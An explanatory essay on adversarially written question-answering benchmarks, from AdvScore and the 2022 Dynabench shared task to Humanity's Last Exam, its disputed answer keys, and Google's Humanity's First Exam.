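$$\text{AdvScore}_j = \frac{\mu_j}{1+\delta_j}\,(1+\kappa_j)$$

where δ measures how much the expert answerers' chances of success differ. It is there to mark down ambiguous questions. The factor κ rewards questions that separate strong answerers from weak ones. Its definition involves the area under a curve, but for any positive discriminability γ that area is simply γ, so κ = 1 − e^(−γ). A question that skilled people get right 70% of the time and skilled models 50%, with δ = 0.1 and κ = 0.9, scores 0.2 ÷ 1.1 × 1.9, or about 0.35. A dataset's score is the average over its questions.

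AdvScore corrects the flaw in the earlier rule by Sung and colleagues, because a question that is easier for models now has a negative margin. The researchers compared four datasets:

| Dataset | Margin μ | Discriminability κ | Disagreement δ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA, the researchers' own trivia set | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe, from *Trick Me If You Can* | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
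| FM2, fact-checking claims from a game | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle, two-step general knowledge | −0.12 | 0.93 | 0.11 | −0.21 |

When a score is negative, high discriminability lowers it further, and disagreement among experts, which should count against a question, raises it towards zero. Bamboogle therefore scores lower than FM2 partly because it is the more informative test, so only the sign of a negative score is useful.

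The sign of the score is useful for deciding when to retire a test. TrickMe was the most adversarial set for 2020 models, but its score fell sharply over the next four years. Bamboogle and FM2 have had negative scores since 2022, so models now do better on them than people do. AdvQA's score fell least. Its writers worked in spring 2023 with an interface that showed them answers from DistilBERT and T5, two fairly small models. Skilled people still had an advantage on its questions over models as recent as GPT-4 and Llama 3, which is some evidence that questions written against weak models can stay hard for stronger ones.

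The result is not strong evidence, because editors and expert players had also cut the set from 399 questions to 182, and a newer set has had less time to go out of date. The same team designed both the score and the dataset that ranked first, and the newest models they tested are from 2024. AdvScore also requires many human answers. For AdvQA alone, the researchers needed 1,839, from eight teams of trivia experts and 165 crowdworkers.

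AdvScore addresses Bowman's objection about absolute scores, since questions that defeat people as well as models score low, but it does not detect the unfair rankings. Its item response model estimates a single skill for each answerer from answers to the same questions. In the worked example, if B's errors are independent, B would come out as far more skilled than A, and the questions that separated them would get a high κ, although the two models are equally good on everything else.

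## Does the method still work against models that write free answers?

The answer to every Track 1 question had to be one continuous span of the passage. The Fireworks team thought this format was nearly exhausted in 2022. Romero Diaz and colleagues found the model "extremely difficult" to fool, partly because it handled vocabulary and syntax well and partly because one-span answers give question writers few ways to make a question hard.

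One of their own questions begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass" and continues for another 17 words. Put plainly, the question is what Buffy knew about the person she died to protect. The answer is the same, so the convoluted wording only makes the question harder to parse. The team expected adversarial sets of this kind to become "skewed towards long and unnatural examples", because a strong model answers the plain questions, leaving only the odd ones.

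That prediction was probably a little too pessimistic for 2022. The longhorns team fooled the same model with their question about the Grand Ole Opry in 1935, which a person might really ask, although few passages allow such a question.

### Rewarding natural questions

Romero Diaz and colleagues suggested that annotation platforms include a naturalness score, to encourage questions that would be useful in the real world. They did not specify who would award it or how it would count. One simple way would be to multiply each success by its naturalness:

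$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j\, n_j$$

Here v is 1 if question j fooled the model and passed validation and 0 otherwise, and n is the question's naturalness, from 0 to 1. Suppose that contorted questions fool the model 60% of the time and have a naturalness of 0.3, while plain ones fool it 25% of the time and have a naturalness of 0.9. The contorted questions would score 0.18 on average and the plain ones 0.225, so a team would do better to write plainly. Under the contest's actual rules, the contorted questions would have won easily.

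Measuring n is the hard part. People could rate each question, but that adds another round of paid judgments. Software could rate them by the probability a language model gives to the wording, but this would also mark down unusual but reasonable questions, such as those Fireworks wrote in the voice of a five-year-old.

The team's other suggestion, which may be more practical, was to show annotators charts of the model's training data so that they could write kinds of questions that were rare in that data. For instance, an annotator who knows that the data has few questions about causes could look for errors there rather than in strange syntax.

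### Why a free answer is harder to mark

Romero Diaz and colleagues thought the method might be more valuable in generative tasks, where the model composes its answer. A writer could ask for an explanation, a comparison or a summary, and would not need odd wording to make the question difficult. They also repeated a warning from the Dynabench paper that moving to generative tasks would not be straightforward.

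When a model must answer with a span from the passage, the number of possible answers is limited. Fireworks' passages averaged about 160 words, and a 160-word passage has 160 × 161 ÷ 2 = 12,880 spans, nearly all of them obviously wrong. A free answer can state the same fact in many ways, combine a true detail with a false one, or be hedged.

Word-overlap F1 is a poor measure of free answers. Suppose the reference answer is "Hillsboro Theatre" and a model writes "In 1935 the Grand Ole Opry played at the Hillsboro Theatre in Nashville". The model's answer has eleven words, excluding articles, and shares two with the reference, so F1 is 4/13, or about 0.31, and the contest's software would count it as wrong. The answer "not the Hillsboro Theatre" would score 0.8 and count as right. A language model can mark the answers instead, but it makes errors too, and a writer in the loop needs the verdict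 within seconds.

Generative models also often sample their words, so the same model can answer a question correctly one time and wrongly the next. If a model answers a question correctly 97% of the time, a writer who asks it 20 times has a 46% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.97²⁰). Recording the question as one that fools the model would then be misleading. A fair test has to ask the question several times and record how often the model fails, which multiplies the computation needed to judge each question.

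### What became of the shared task and Dynabench

The organisers chose extractive question answering for the 2022 competition and said they hoped to extend it to other language tasks "in future iterations". The ACL Anthology has no proceedings from a second edition, if there was one.

Dynabench moved towards a broader purpose. When MLCommons took over its development, it announced plans for a new release that would support more types of benchmark. It also intended to use the platform for DataPerf, a competition on the quality of datasets and of the algorithms that select or improve them. DataPerf is close to the idea behind Track 2, but has less to do with the platform's original purpose, which was to have people try to outwit a live model. The announcement covers only plans, so it doesn't show how much adversarial writing continued on Dynabench afterwards.

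### Writing against language models in 2023

Sung and colleagues were among those who extended the method beyond spans. Their trivia-writing competition, which also produced the scoring rule described earlier, avoided most of the marking problem by fixing the answer first. Each writer chose a Wikipedia page, took its title as the answer, and wrote a question that led to it.

While the writer typed a question, the interface showed the output of several systems. Two search systems looked for relevant Wikipedia text, one by matching words and the other, called DPR, by comparing meanings. DistilBERT extracted an answer from the retrieved text, and T5 generated one without it. The interface also highlighted the words that had most influenced the prediction. Writers were instructed to revise the question if the correct title was the top search result. If a system's answer did not match the title,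 the interface displayed "Fooled This Machine".

ChatGPT was too slow to include in this live loop, so writers learned whether they had beaten it only after finishing a set of questions. The competition therefore tested whether questions written against weaker systems also defeat a stronger one, not what people can do when they probe the stronger one directly.

On 65% of the questions, ChatGPT and DPR both failed. Sung and colleagues take this as evidence that writers who target a retrieval system also stump ChatGPT. This is weak evidence, because DPR got only 3% of the questions right, so its failures are almost useless for predicting which questions ChatGPT would miss. ChatGPT's score on ordinary trivia by the same writers would have been a better baseline. The comparison with people is more convincing, since the best human team beat the best machine 79 to 21.

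Some of ChatGPT's errors came from missing information. When asked which actor defended his wife with a slap at an awards show, it named Brad Pitt and invented a justification. Will Smith's slap happened in 2022, probably after ChatGPT's training data ended. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the relevant Wikipedia text, it answered correctly. Questions of this kind stop being adversarial once a model can search the web.

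The questions that best separated strong answerers from weak ones tended to combine familiar clues in a new way, require expert knowledge, or rely on mismatched times. Questions based on logic and calculation appeared among both the good and the poor questions.

The move to free-answer trivia also made it harder to catch the vague questions that some writers resorted to, because validators had no passage to check them against, as they would in an extractive task. Even the researchers' own example of a good question is faulty. It describes a science-fiction film about class struggle on a train, made by a Korean director "but not by the director of Parasite". *Snowpiercer* fits the rest of the description, but Bong Joon-ho directed both films. The question therefore has no correct answer, and a model's failure on it is not evidence of a weakness.

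### Humanity's Last Exam

The largest recent collection built on the same principle is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, assembled it from questions written by nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. *Nature* published the study in January 2026 (University of Sydney, 2026).

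The screening worked as follows:

1. A contributor submitted a question with its answer and a worked solution.
2. Several leading models attempted it. These were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image.
3. GPT-4o compared each model's answer with the contributor's.
4. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could survive one correct answer, since a model might have guessed.
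5. Reviewers with graduate degrees commented on the question and helped to improve it, and organisers or expert reviewers made the final selection.

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly. If a model got a question right by faulty reasoning, the rules encouraged contributors to change it, for example by adding answer options. As in the 2022 loop, contributors could learn from a model's success and try again, but they faced up to six models at once. Max Bartolo, who had answered entrants' queries about the shared task, is a listed contributor.

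Phan and colleagues solved the marking problem by banning open-ended and subjective questions and requiring short answers that are easy to check. A model's response can be any length, but another model, o3-mini, marks only the final answer against the reference. This gives models much more freedom than selecting a span, though the marking is still far from marking an essay. Neither this exam nor the trivia competition tested the hope that Romero Diaz and colleagues had for generative tasks, because both collected only questions with one short answer.

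The questions are unnatural in a different way from the one about Buffy. Their wording is fairly direct, but very few people would need to know the answers. One asks how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports, and another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of the Psalms. Contributors made the questions difficult by requiring rare knowledge and long reasoning, so writing them took experts. The prize fund was $500,000, or $200 for each public question, compared with about a dollar per example for *Adversarial NLI*. Many contributors also worked for the chance to be named as co-authors.

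The best text-only score at launch was 13.4%, by o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, which was not in the screening panel. o1, which was in the panel, scored 7.8% even though it had failed nearly every question during screening. Phan and colleagues attribute such scores to randomness in the models' answers. If o1 answers a question correctly on one attempt in five, it has an 80% chance of failing its single screening attempt, but will still get the question right one time in five afterwards. They kept such questions in the dataset and warned that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

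Scores then rose quickly. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 40.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 39.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the text-only questions as originally released. Contributors had kept these questions because the best models of 2024 failed on them, and about a year later new models could answer two in five. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, now lists the exam among the legacy evaluations on its methods page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and lists a set called HLE-Diamond in its current index.

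### How many of the exam's answers are wrong?

The weaker part of the exam's screening was the check that questions were sound. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes, as it would for many solutions.

In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse claimed in the title of an audit that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Phan and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that experts in their own review had disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health. The figure rose to 25% when they counted any question that at least one reviewer objected to, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method. For the whole public set they estimate 15.4%, from a sample of 200 questions, with a standard error of about 2.6 points.

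They mainly argue that one dissenting expert is often mistaken. In several cases a single reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. They add that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders cannot easily check, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. The first point is a good reason to use several reviewers and let the author respond. The point about contributors' experiments is a weaker defence, because outsiders who cannot check an answer also cannot tell an expert's insight from a mistake.

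Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba then went through all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions corrected only the worked solution, which plays no part in scoring, so the share of sound questions was higher than the 27% accepted unchanged.

A better estimate comes from the effect of the revisions on the models' scores. If only a share s of the questions changed in wording or answer, and scores on the rest stayed the same, then

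$$\text{gain on all questions} = s \times \text{gain on the changed questions}$$

GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on the changed questions, so s, the share of questions changed, is about 26%. The figure is almost exactly the same for five of the seven models in the published table, and 24% and 29% for the other two. By this calculation, Alibaba's team changed the wording or answer of about a quarter of the text-only questions. That is close to the share Phan and colleagues found in the life sciences when they counted single objections.

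The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the models. The last column is calculated from the others with s = 26%.

| Model | All questions, as released | All questions, after revision | Changed questions, as released | Changed questions, after revision | Unchanged questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 | 46 |
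| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 | 31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 | 24 |

After revision, every model scored higher on the changed questions than on the unchanged ones, and the weaker models scored much higher. One explanation is that the screening, like earlier adversarial collections, let through ordinary questions with wrong answer keys. But the revisers also used models' answers as supporting evidence when they repaired questions, which could have pulled the new answers towards those that models tend to give. Readers cannot separate the two effects using the published scores. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models and scored some of them on the revised exam.

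One revision shows how hard it can be to decide. In speculative decoding, one model drafts words and another accepts or rejects them. The question was what share of the words is accepted when both models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value, and say the original confused theory with engineering noise. But a question writer who had run such a system might have been testing whether models knew about that noise, and Phan and colleagues wanted to include this kind of hands-on knowledge.

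Phan and colleagues also promised HLE-Rolling, a version they would update regularly with corrections and new questions. This revives Dynabench's idea of fresh rounds for a test that began as a fixed set. Researchers could switch to it once models come close to the maximum score on the original.

### Everyday questions that models still miss

In November 2026 Google took the opposite approach. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test of 544 simple prompts, some with images, that people should find easy. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. They chose the first prompt in each family for its simplicity, "relatability" and "shock value", meaning that a leading model's failure on it would be surprising. The first two criteria serve much the same purpose as the naturalness score that Fireworks proposed.

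Some of the prompts, however, are not things people would really ask. One is a request for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The rules of the 2022 contest banned a very similar question, about the third word in a passage.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% on a stricter score that requires consistent success on a whole family. Kelly and colleagues see this as a serious lack of reliability, but some of the drop comes from requiring several successes instead of one. If the stricter score requires four, as its name (pass⁴) suggests, a model that is right 97% of the time and makes its errors independently would pass 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the families, which is only a little higher than the observed average.

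Across all 18 models tested, 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. That leaves little room to fool the strongest models with short, natural questions in text alone. In 2022, a writer could fool the Dynabench model with a plain question about the Grand Ole Opry, while the best models of 2026 miss only 2% to 4% of a set designed to expose embarrassing mistakes.

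Google is still collecting such mistakes from the public. Its *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* announces a three-week contest, closing on 15 December, for everyday questions that current models get wrong. The contest runs on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and is meant to keep the test up to date as models improve.
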